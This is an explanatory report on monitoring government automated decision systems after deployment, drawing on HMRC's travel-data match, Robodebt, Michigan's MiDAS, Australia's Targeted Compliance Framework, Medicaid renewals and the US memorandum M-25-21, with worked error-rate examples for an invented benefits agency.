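# Monitoring government AI systems after deployment: records, sampling, published usage data and regular public hearings

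## How a government AI system reaches decisions, and what monitoring means

Public agencies use software to make, or help officials make, decisions about benefits, policing, immigration and health care. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or supplies a main basis for it, whether the software learns from data or follows written rules. US federal policy has a narrower term, high-impact AI, for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights, safety or access to services. Monitoring such a system after deployment means measuring whom it affects, how often it is wrong, and whether that changes.

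Benefits claims are a good example because most follow a similar path. The claimant applies, the agency compares the application with other records, software scores or flags the claim, a caseworker decides, the agency sends a letter, and the claimant may appeal.

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a month. Its system denies 20,000 of them, and 5% of those denials are normally wrong, meaning that a correct application of the rules would have granted the claim. This 5% wrongful denial rate amounts to 1,000 wrong denials a month, though the percentage may look respectable in a report to a minister.

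A recent British case followed the same path. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC began matching claimants against Home Office travel records in 2024 to find those who had moved abroad. After a pilot, it opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025 and stopped each family's payments when it opened the enquiry. By April 2026 it had found 38% of those claimants ineligible and 59%, or 14,156, eligible. HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making because staff made each suspension by hand, but the data match was still the main basis for stopping the payments.

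### The path of a claim

A claim starts as answers on a form, which then pass to one or more other computer systems. The Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility Enrollment Systems* (2025) describes some US states where one application feeds several back-end systems, which different agencies may own, and others where a single system handles the form. An answer can get lost or change its meaning on the way. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has a tool that matches the health condition a claimant enters to the closest entry on a central list. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* reports that 87% of the matches are correct. Claimants would probably spot a wrong match at once if the agency showed them what it had recorded.

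Data matching uses records collected for another purpose. The Home Office data came mainly from passenger details that carriers submit before travel, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. The 2025 matching used only flights, so people who flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned, as did people who flew from Northern Ireland and came back across the Irish land border. HMRC knew that the data could not establish residence. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for continuing UK employment, which removed about one match in eight. HMRC dropped this check for the rollout because the experienced staff were not available and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. At this step, only officials who know where the data comes from can notice a problem before it reaches a claimant.

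The system then produces a score or flag. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes software that estimates the probability of fraud when a new claimant asks for an early payment, and refers high-risk requests to an official. Such a model can flag people in one group on weaker grounds than people in another. The Department's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) found that the model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, while a referral in the older group was 0.58 times as likely to be correct. A referral counted as correct if an official went on to refuse the payment, so even a wrongful refusal counted as a success for the model. No claimant or caseworker could see this disparity in a single file, so an analyst has to compare results across all the files. The Department decided to retrain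 the model and keep using it in the meantime.

Agencies tend to present the caseworker as the main safeguard. Michigan's benefits department, which uses AI-assisted case reading to flag discrepancies in food aid cases, said that staff remain responsible for every decision, according to the Daily Press' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). How much protection this gives depends on what the caseworker knows and has time to check. The Department for Work and Pensions does not show its officials the risk score or tell them that the model made the referral, and it mixes in control cases, so that officials do not prejudge a case because it was flagged. HMRC also involved a person in every suspension, but 14,156 eligible claimants still lost payments. Supervisors can monitor this step by tracking the override rate, the share of system outputs that officials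 change.

The decision letter should give the claimant enough information to contest a mistake. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), an analysis of a decade of US lawsuits, describes a "devastating human toll" where agencies adopted such tools without effective notice, input, oversight and accountability. HMRC sent claimants who had travelled to European Economic Area countries a 14-page letter with over 70 questions, which it had not tested on anyone. A call centre is well placed to notice a problem like this. Weekly calls rose from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September 2025 to 13% two weeks later, according to the National Audit Office. HMRC recognised that it needed to act around mid-October, when members of Parliament and the press were also raising the problem. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, so an agency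 that watched only complaints would have missed it.

An appeal is the claimant's last chance, and appeal results are among the few signs of error that reach outsiders. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) reported that more than half of appealed unemployment insurance denials were overturned in California, compared with less than a quarter in the rest of the country. This share is called the reversal rate. California's figure is a warning sign, but it does not give the wrongful denial rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample of people denied. The invented agency could have a reversal rate of 50% and a wrongful denial rate of 5% in the same month.

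### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

A false positive is an honest claim that the system flags. A false negative is a fraudulent claim that it lets through. The base rate is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, and it affects the result more than most people expect.

Suppose that 1% of the invented agency's claims are fraudulent. (The Legislative Analyst’s Office put fraud in California's regular unemployment programme at probably under 1% of claims.) Suppose also that the agency's fraud flag is right 90% of the time on honest and dishonest claimants alike. One month then looks like this:

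| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 10,800 | 89,200 | 100,000 |

Of 10,800 flagged claims, 900 are fraudulent. That is 8.3%, so the flag is wrong about roughly eleven of every twelve people it picks out. Nothing is broken. Ten per cent of a very large honest group is simply a bigger number than 90% of a very small dishonest one. In general, with base rate *b*, a share *s* of fraudulent claims flagged and a share *f* of honest claims flagged, the share of flags that are correct is

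*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With a base rate of 10%, the same flag would be right half the time. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows the same effect in COMPAS, a US tool that scores criminal defendants. In a group where 17.3% of defendants reoffended violently, 47% of the tool's flags were correct. If the base rate were 2% and the tool were just as good at telling violent reoffenders from other defendants, a projected 8% of its flags would be correct.

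In its pilot, HMRC drew a random sample of 200,000 claimants and investigated 4,183 whom the travel data had matched. It found that 2,245 were ineligible and 1,938 were not. The travel data wrongly matched only about 1% of the eligible people in the sample, but those people made up 46% of the matches. Of the enquiries HMRC opened after the payroll check, 61% found an ineligible claimant and 39% involved eligible people whose payments had stopped. HMRC took the 61% figure as support for suspending payments immediately.

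At very low base rates, false flags can far outnumber correct ones. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration held certain telephone claims for three days to check them for fraud. *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports that the agency found two probable frauds in over 110,000 claims, while processing of retirement claims slowed by 25%. The invented agency's flag, applied to those claims, would have picked out about 11,000 honest people.

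A flag is still useful. In the invented agency, it raises the chance of fraud from 1% to 8%, which justifies opening the file but not stopping the payment. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) found that California's unemployment agency stopped payments on 1.1 million flagged claims without warning, and that more than 600,000 of them were legitimate. HMRC has changed its process and, since March 2026, has given claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments.

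False negatives are harder to detect, since nobody normally examines a claim that the model did not flag. The Department for Work and Pensions therefore sends officials a random sample of requests that its model rated low risk. It reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a sample that mixes low-risk and high-risk requests. That ratio does not show how often the model's referrals are wrong, which is what a claimant would most want to know. If 1% of the requests in the comparison sample were fraudulent, about 97% of the model's referrals would still be wrong.

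### Written rules, learned patterns and language models

What an agency has to watch for depends partly on how the software works. Some systems follow written rules. For the Scottish Child Payment, a computer makes the award if the claim meets the criteria and otherwise hands the case off, so it never refuses a claim itself (mygov.scot, *Automated decision making*). An outsider can check written rules against the law. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, turned eligibility guidelines into their own code, ran households modelled on census data through a real screening tool, and looked for cases where the two disagreed. They found major errors. A mistake in a written rule affects every household in the same position, which also makes it fairly easy to reproduce.

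The Universal Credit model is a different kind of system because it was trained on the outcomes of past requests. No statute contains its formula, so an analyst has to judge it by its results. Those results can worsen as fraudsters and claimants change their behaviour, even if the software stays the same.

Another difficulty is that systems built on language models, which read and write ordinary text, can produce different outputs from the same input. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note this in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, their survey for the US standards institute NIST. Suppose such a system summarises a claimant's medical letter for the caseworker. It may summarise the letter correctly in one test and still get it wrong the next time, so a tester has to run the case many times and record how often the summary changes.

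### Measuring a system and having the power to act

A one-off review assesses a system once, usually before launch. Continuous monitoring measures the system repeatedly while it is in use, on a fixed schedule or without interruption. Governments have put most of their effort into one-off reviews. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that information gathered before deployment cannot fully predict effects that depend on how people use a system.

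One reason is drift, a change after launch in the cases, data or surroundings that makes a system perform differently from when its owners tested it. HMRC's pilot had used absences from the previous 12 months, but the rollout data reached back five years, which nobody had planned. HMRC discovered the change only after the rollout had begun, because the figure it could see, the proportion of claimants who matched, had stayed about the same. The longer window made HMRC more likely to question claims for children born after the supposed absence. It is hard to say how much harm this did. The share of matches that proved ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38%, but HMRC had also begun to accept confirmation by telephone, which probably made eligibility easier to prove.

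Monitoring relies on usage data, meaning counts and records of how often an agency uses a system, which staff use it, on whom, for what purpose and with what result. The invented agency's usage data include its 20,000 monthly denials and the number that caseworkers reverse. Stein and colleagues would class a family's missed rent after a wrong denial as impact information rather than usage data, and an agency usually has to ask about it.

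Monitoring means measuring what a system does, while oversight is the power to act on those measurements, for example by changing or stopping the system. HMRC did some monitoring during the rollout, tracking compliant and non-compliant claims, losses prevented and telephone calls. But its internal auditors found that no senior official was responsible for the operation and no committee was responsible for approving its move into routine use. Staff at a workshop in May 2025 had removed the early payroll check on their own authority. A cross-government board had reviewed the data sharing and recommended it for approval, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the matches, and HMRC did not tell the board about the changes. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October. When it restarted in March 2026, it opened 50 a week, later 100, and a working group led by a director now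 uses the performance figures to decide whether that number may rise.

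## Why continuous monitoring finds problems that a single review misses

A review before launch covers a system, its data, the law and the staff as they are at that moment. HMRC changed the data and the staff between its pilot and its rollout. Similar changes can affect any approved system, often without anyone deciding to make them.

### How an approved system goes wrong later

The simplest change is in who applies. Suppose the invented agency's software estimates people's weekly earnings from quarterly totals. Among the people it denies, the decision is wrong for 2% of those with steady wages and 32% of those with irregular wages. At first, people with irregular wages make up a tenth of the denials, and 5% of all denials are wrong. Then a large local employer moves to casual contracts. People with irregular wages come to make up a third of the denials, which raises the overall rate to 12%.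 The software is as accurate for each group as before, so repeating the original test on the original mix of cases would not detect the increase.

The law can change while the code stays the same. Testers often compare software with its written specification, so outdated software will pass if nobody has updated the specification either.

Repairs and updates can introduce new faults. In Australia's system for penalising job seekers, fixes for two earlier errors caused a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). When an outside supplier maintains the software, the officials who rely on it may not know it has been updated. Connecting an AI system to other tools can also change its performance, as Stein and Dunlop point out in *Safe beyond sale* (2024).

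An agency may also start using an approved system for a new purpose. For example, a short-staffed manager at the invented agency might let the fraud flag stop payments instead of just opening files. The flag would be as accurate as before, but most of the people who lost money would be honest.

Finally, staff can come to defer to the software. A caseworker who has seen it get hundreds of cases right has less reason to check the next one, and managers can make it needlessly hard to disagree. Consultants sensibly advised Michigan's unemployment agency to have examiners review the fraud findings that its new software recommended. But they also advised requiring a manager's approval when an examiner disagreed with the software, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. An examiner with a heavy caseload would soon learn to agree.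 A supervisor would then see the override rate fall, which could mean either that the software had improved or that examiners had stopped checking its findings.

### What each month of delay costs

Suppose one of these faults raises the invented agency's wrongful denial rate from 5% to 12%. With 20,000 denials a month, wrongful denials rise from 1,000 to 2,400, so the fault adds 1,400 a month for as long as it lasts.

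How long it lasts depends on the schedule of reviews. If a review takes place every *T* months and the fault is equally likely to begin at any time, it will wait *T*/2 months on average for the next one. If the reviewers then need *r* months to report, and the agency stops the fault on the day they do, the expected harm is

extra wrongful denials = 1,400 × (*T*/2 + *r*).

| Schedule | Average wait | Time to report | Extra wrongful denials |
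|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | 6 months | 2 months | 11,200 |
| Monthly check | Half a month | Half a month | 1,400 |

The monthly figure applies if the first sample reveals the fault. If only the second sample does, the figure doubles to 2,800, which is still a quarter of the yearly figure. If an agency reviewed its system only before launch, there is no later review to find the fault, which will continue until somebody happens to notice it.

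The formula leaves out the time the agency takes to act, which can matter more than the review schedule. Each month of delay adds another 1,400 wrongly denied claims. If the agency found the fault through a monthly check and then spent ten months taking advice, almost exactly as long as an Australian department took, it would wrongly deny 15,400 extra claims. That is more than if it had relied on a yearly review and acted at once.

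### Three systems and their dates

The table gives dates for three systems that harmed large numbers of people. The first available warning is the earliest clear evidence of the fault that officials had or could have obtained, whether or not they acted on it.

| System | Launch | First available warning | First official finding | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS (Michigan) | October 2013 | Fraud figures for 2014, available by March 2015 | State audit, February 2016 | August 2015 |
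| Robodebt (Australia) | 2015 | Legal advice, November 2014 | Federal Court, November 2019 | November 2019 |
| Targeted Compliance Framework (Australia) | July 2018, with the fault starting in April 2022 | Outside lawyers, September 2023 | Ombudsman, August 2025 | July 2024 |

In two of the three cases, the agency stopped before any official body had published a finding. In the third, the warning came before the launch.

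### Michigan's fraud figures

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, looked for discrepancies between what unemployment claimants and their employers had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when it detected one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, claimants received a finding of intentional fraud if they failed to answer within 10 to 14 days, or if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even when they also answered that they had not meant to mislead anyone. The penalty could reach four times the alleged overpayment, and the state unemployment agency could take it from tax refunds and wages without going to court.

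Complaints and appeals were slow to reveal the problem. Many of the accused had stopped claiming benefits months or years earlier, and the notices went to old addresses or online accounts they no longer checked. *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* (Kruth, 2015) describes an electrician, David Vela, who learned of the charge when he began losing a quarter of his pay each week. The agency had sent the notice to the wrong address two years before.

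The agency's routine returns to the US Department of Labor gave a much quicker signal. On 19 May 2015 Luke Shaefer, a professor of social work, and Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, sent the Department a memo based on those returns. Gerdes (2016) reprints it in *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*. In 2014 Michigan had recorded more than five times its usual number of fraud cases, and twice as many as in the previous record year, while new claims fell by 9%. The agency had once attributed about 10% of overpayments to fraud, but now attributed over a third.

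Those numbers could have meant that the new system was catching fraud that staff had missed. Appeal results could help show whether it was. The state's auditor general later calculated that judges had upheld only 8% of fraud findings on appeal between October 2013 and March 2015. The agency was a party to those appeals, so it could have calculated the figure itself at any time.

Michigan's unemployment agency had some reason not to look for problems, because a 2011 law let it keep part of what it collected from people it accused of fraud. Shaefer and Gray were also alarmed by the number of eligibility decisions, which had risen steeply as claims fell. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, presented the same trend as a success. In a case study advertising its work, the company said more efficient decision-making had brought Michigan an extra $9 million in federal administrative funding.

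The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) confirms that the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. This followed a federal lawsuit in April, the memo in May and Kruth's report in July, and it is hard to say which of them mattered most. The state's audit of MiDAS came out in February 2016 (Michigan Office of the Auditor General, *Archive 2016*), six months too late to influence that decision. Its findings were still useful. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that the $47 million system had approved and paid benefits, then reversed its own approvals and demanded the money back.

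The full scale became clear later still. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review in December 2016 had put the error rate of the computer's decisions at 93%. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final figures. The agency re-examined 62,784 fraud cases that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. That is about 44,000 reversals, or about 1,900 for each month of automatic findings. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They may therefore have owed a repayment, but not a fraud penalty.

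The reversals in investigated cases show the risk of relying on human review. Staff could also decide cases, but they used the same written decision rules as the software, and those rules treated a failure to respond as fraud. The two reversal rates can't be used to measure how much the investigators helped, because their cases may have been different from the start.

Overall, the agency reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, while judges had declined to uphold 92% of those that people did appeal. The appeals overstated the error rate, as one would expect if people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but they were evidence more than two years earlier that the rate was high. At such rates, a supervisor who reread twenty files in November 2013 would almost certainly have noticed the problem, provided they weighed the evidence afresh instead of reapplying the rules.

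### A change in the law that the software did not follow

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions of their benefits. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy, and another agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits and imposes the penalties. After a third failure in the framework's final stage, a Services Australia official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none and recorded the failure, the software immediately cancelled the payment, and the person lost four weeks' support.

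Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which the official "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. Neither agency changed the software or the procedure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations from April 2022 until July 2024, which affected 964 people, were unlawful. Even a thorough review at the launch in 2018 could not have found this fault, which arose only when the law changed.

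The problem arose from a misunderstanding inside the department. The policy team thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021, when it read a draft of the bill and asked what removing "must" would do. It described a meeting on the matter as "critically important". The department replied that it did not expect any process to change, and Services Australia did not pursue the question.

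Both agencies were already monitoring the system, but this was not enough. The department tested whether its software followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman saw no assurance that it tested whether those rules followed the law. Services Australia had a quality check designed to find decisions that the legislation did not support, but its staff believed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so the check was unlikely to find them. If the same staff had examined a random sample every month, they would probably have reported a wrongful cancellation rate of zero. The delay calculation therefore holds only if reviewers work from the current statute rather than the agency's manual.

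Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the law changed, while advising the department on something else. The department took nearly six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the period, around 350 of the 964 came after the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused in September 2023, but thought the draft advice in March gave it enough reason to act. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the pause, under a related provision that the department did not suspend until late September.

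Regular checks did find some of the framework's other faults. In February 2024, routine assurance work uncovered the error that arose from the earlier fixes, and the department had corrected it by April. But another error, which had pushed 88 people into the penalty stage too early, had been there since the launch in July 2018, and staff did not find it until May 2024. The difference seems to be what staff compared, since they found the older error by checking the written business rules against what the software actually did.

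The department had hired Deloitte to examine the whole system, and by June 2025 Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. Deloitte traced harm to job seekers partly to flaws in the original design and partly to the unforeseen effects of successive changes.

### What monthly figures revealed about Medicaid renewals

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is a useful comparison because states reported their results every month. States had to keep people enrolled during the pandemic, and when that rule ended in 2023, they began checking everyone's eligibility again. Federal rules require them to try an automatic renewal first, using data they already hold, and to do this for each person separately.

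KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Ex Parte Renewals During the Unwinding* reports that thirty states were handling automatic Medicaid renewals by household. If the state could not renew everyone in a family automatically, it sent forms to all of them, and if the family did not return the forms, it removed them all. Income limits are generally higher for children than for adults, so a child often still qualified when a parent did not, and the state already had the information to show this. By the states' estimates, roughly 500,000 people wrongly lost coverage.

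Officials probably did not find this error through the monthly figures. In its 21 September account of the problem, CMS (2023), the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, referred to assessments of whether each state's automatic renewals complied with the rule at the individual level. Those assessments examined how the systems worked, which a monthly total cannot show because it adds together a parent who no longer qualifies and a child whom the state should have renewed without any form. The totals may have led officials to look harder at renewals, but to find the error, somebody had to look at what happened to different members of the same family.

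The figures were also slow to reach the public. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Unwinding Watch* records that the federal release of 31 May 2024 covered renewals in February, with preliminary results for March. Federal officials may have seen the numbers sooner. If the results of the invented agency's monthly check took two and a half months to arrive instead of half a month, the fault would cause 4,200 extra wrongful denials, three times as many as before.

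States face a similar problem with the Medicaid work requirements due in January 2027, when they will have to verify one more condition for many adults. Some people will lose coverage because they did not work enough hours, and others because they did not return a form, even though the state already had payroll records showing they worked. The second group is more important to monitor, but monthly reports will reveal it only if states have to count it separately.

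### When an early review would have been better

The best argument against relying on monitoring is that it finds faults only after harm has begun. Suppose the invented agency's system has the fault at launch. The first monthly check comes a month later and takes half a month to report, and by then the agency has wrongly denied 2,100 extra claims. If the first review came after a year, the number would be 19,600, while a competent review before launch would prevent all of these denials.

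Robodebt was a fault of this sort. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with tax office records, and averaged the recorded income over time. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when they claimed benefits, averaging would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, and an honest claimant would appear to have hidden half a year's earnings. The royal commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that the scheme took more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people.

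Officials had enough information to prevent this before it started. A June 2014 minute from the Department of Human Services set out the scheme's main features but did not identify the law as an obstacle. In November, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging did not accord with the legislation, as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts, but the department did not pass the advice on. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, a Human Services official, objected that same year that the proposal was going forward without testing. A review that asked whether averaging was lawful, and waited for the answer, would have stopped the scheme before it harmed any claimants.

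The MiDAS case also partly supports early review. In another opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that MiDAS, too, averaged income over a quarter and spread it across every week, even when the claimant had truthfully reported weeks without any. The software also had no way to judge whether a claimant had meant to deceive. A reviewer could have seen both problems on paper in 2013. Of the three systems, only the Targeted Compliance Framework had a central fault that was impossible to find at launch, and a legal check when Parliament changed the wording in 2022 would have caught it. Agencies therefore need an early review and another whenever the law or the software changes. They need monitoring for problems those reviews miss and for changes that nobody announces, such as a shift in who applies.

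A harder objection is that officials often carry on despite warnings. In June 2017 Peter Hanks, a leading barrister, argued at a conference that Robodebt was unlawful. JURIST's *Robodebt scheme Royal Commission hearings confirm the Australian government was warned* (2023) reports that senior officials were briefed on his remarks. Alan Tudge, who had been the responsible minister, later told the Royal Commission that checking the scheme's legality was the job of the department's counsel.

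In March 2019 a government solicitor advised that the robodebt scheme was probably unlawful. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the department then dropped a $40,000 debt against Madeleine Masterton, who had challenged it in court, and so avoided a ruling on income averaging. The government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, the same month the Federal Court ruled such a debt unlawful.

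A monthly error rate would probably not have changed the minds of people who had already set aside legal advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) listed lawyers, a tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner among the checks that might have ended the scheme but did not or could not. The Australian Government, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, accepted that the checks should have worked long before the court's ruling. Just Security's *Government Use of AI is Expanding* suggests that an agency might resist partly because officials who have spent heavily on a system, and who are under pressure to cut budgets, are poor judges of whether it works.

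Still, it matters who can see the warning. Michigan's fraud figures were in federal returns that outsiders could read, so Shaefer and Gray could use them to challenge the state. The automatic findings ended three months after their memo, having lasted 22 months, compared with more than four years for Robodebt. Michigan also faced a lawsuit and bad press, and two cases are too few to show that the open figures made the difference. But nobody outside the Australian government could have used the 2014 legal advice in the same way, because the department that asked for it had not shared it.

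## Deciding which systems must be monitored and who is responsible

When HMRC rolled out its travel-data checks, no senior official was responsible for the operation. An agency can settle responsibility before launch by listing every system it uses, testing each one for its effect on people, naming an official who answers for it, setting a date for the next review, and publishing the result.

### From a list of systems to a named official

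The list should include systems that officials consider low-risk, because otherwise nobody outside the agency can check that judgement. Asking managers what they use will miss some systems, so whoever compiles the list should also read the agency's contracts, data-sharing agreements and software bills.

For the impact test, the agency can ask whether it might treat a claimant differently if the system's output were the only thing that changed. If so, the system needs monitoring. How often to check it depends on how many claimants it affects and how serious a mistake would be.

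The accountable official should run the programme that uses the system and have the power to stop it. Naming one official matters most when two agencies share a system. This was the case with Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, where nobody was responsible for checking whether the software still followed the law.

The review date should move forward if the law, the data, the software or the purpose changes. When the agency publishes its list, it should include the systems it decided not to monitor closely, with reasons, since outsiders have most cause to check those decisions. The invented benefits agency's list might look like this:

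| System | Could a different output change how the agency treats a claimant? | Who answers for it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility software that applies written rules and denies 20,000 claims a month | Yes, directly | Director of claims | Monthly, and before any change in the law |
| Fraud flag, trained on past cases, that picks out 10,800 claims a month | Yes, because staff open a file on each one | Head of investigations | Monthly |
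| Language model that summarises medical letters for caseworkers | Yes, if a summary omits something | Director of claims | Monthly |
| Forecast of calls to the helpline | Hardly | Helpline manager | Yearly, to confirm that its use has not changed |

### What M-25-21 requires of US agencies

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf. Under the Biden administration, agencies had labelled their riskier systems "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". OMB merged the two labels into "high-impact". Its new examples of such systems kept medical devices and biometric identification but, as the trade news site FedScoop noted, did not mention election integrity or copying a person's voice without consent.

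OMB presumes AI is high-impact in fifteen categories of use. One covers benefits, including applications, continuing eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. Others include identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals, diagnosing patients, hiring federal staff, and translation that directly informs an official decision.

If the invented agency were federal, its fraud flag would seem to belong in the benefits category. But an official can tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing that a system does not meet the definition. The agency must then publish a summary of that decision and the reasons for it.

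The usual dispute is whether the output is "a principal basis" for a decision. OMB wrote "a" rather than "the", so a decision can have several principal bases. It also stated that a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Both points favour covering the fraud flag. However, the presumption applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis. An official can therefore avoid both the definition and the presumption by maintaining that the flag only informs the caseworker.

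For each high-impact system, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before launch in a way that reflects real use. If the supplier withholds the code, the agency can submit test cases and observe the results.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. The person who accepts the risk must sign it.
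3. Monitor the system for poor performance and adverse impacts.
4. Train the staff who use it.
5. Provide human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

The signature and the reassessment schedule cover two of the five steps above. OMB wants the risk accepted at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the programme's results. This makes approval quicker, but a junior official who signs may have no power to stop the system later.

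The monitoring duty is loose. Agencies must carry out testing and "periodic human review", "where feasible", to find adverse impacts on the system's performance and security, including any that may break privacy or civil rights law. They must design the monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its context. HMRC's unplanned switch from one year of travel records to five is the kind of change this wording describes. But OMB set no interval, sample size or measure of error. An agency could comply with a yearly review, which in the earlier example allowed eight times as many extra wrongful denials as a monthly check.

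Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified them, and people can opt in or out where possible. Agencies must still apply the practices to these pilots "where practicable". OMB did not define how long a pilot may last.

A chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment, that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

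If a high-impact system does not meet the minimum practices and has no exemption, the agency must safely stop using it. Outsiders have little means of enforcing this because the memorandum creates no rights for the public. The memorandum also excludes national security systems. It does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and Medicaid, so Michigan could launch another system like MiDAS without breaching it.

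### Past failures that would not have counted as AI

OMB's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". As far as the investigations show, Robodebt, MiDAS, the Targeted Compliance Framework, the states' Medicaid renewal software and HMRC's travel-data match did not learn their central rules from data. A government that copied OMB's wording could therefore have left all five off its list. The UK's Universal Credit advances model would have met the definition because it learned from past requests.

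Excluding rule-based systems has some justification, because nearly every government computer follows written rules of some kind, and an expert can check those rules against the law more easily than they can check a trained model. But someone still has to do the checking, and neither Australian agency noticed that its cancellation rule no longer matched the law. The memorandum would also exclude the invented agency's eligibility software, even though it denies 20,000 claims a month. It would be better to apply the impact test first and consider the technology only when choosing how to test the system.

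### What happened on 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to put the seven practices in place. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their inventories (published lists of AI systems).

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
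| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with monitoring protocols unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information about an appeal process for two others |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
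| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system, and had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels, and said it had not had to end any use |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory |

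Veterans Affairs did the most work, though its completed entries show only that it reported having the practices, not that they worked well. NASA told FedScoop that the proper guardrails were in place, which is hard to reconcile with its own entry. The Environmental Protection Agency had a deployed system that fell short of the requirements, and the memorandum required the agency to stop using the system unless it had a waiver.

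Energy's change may have been reasonable. The two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, and a general office assistant is not normally a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights.

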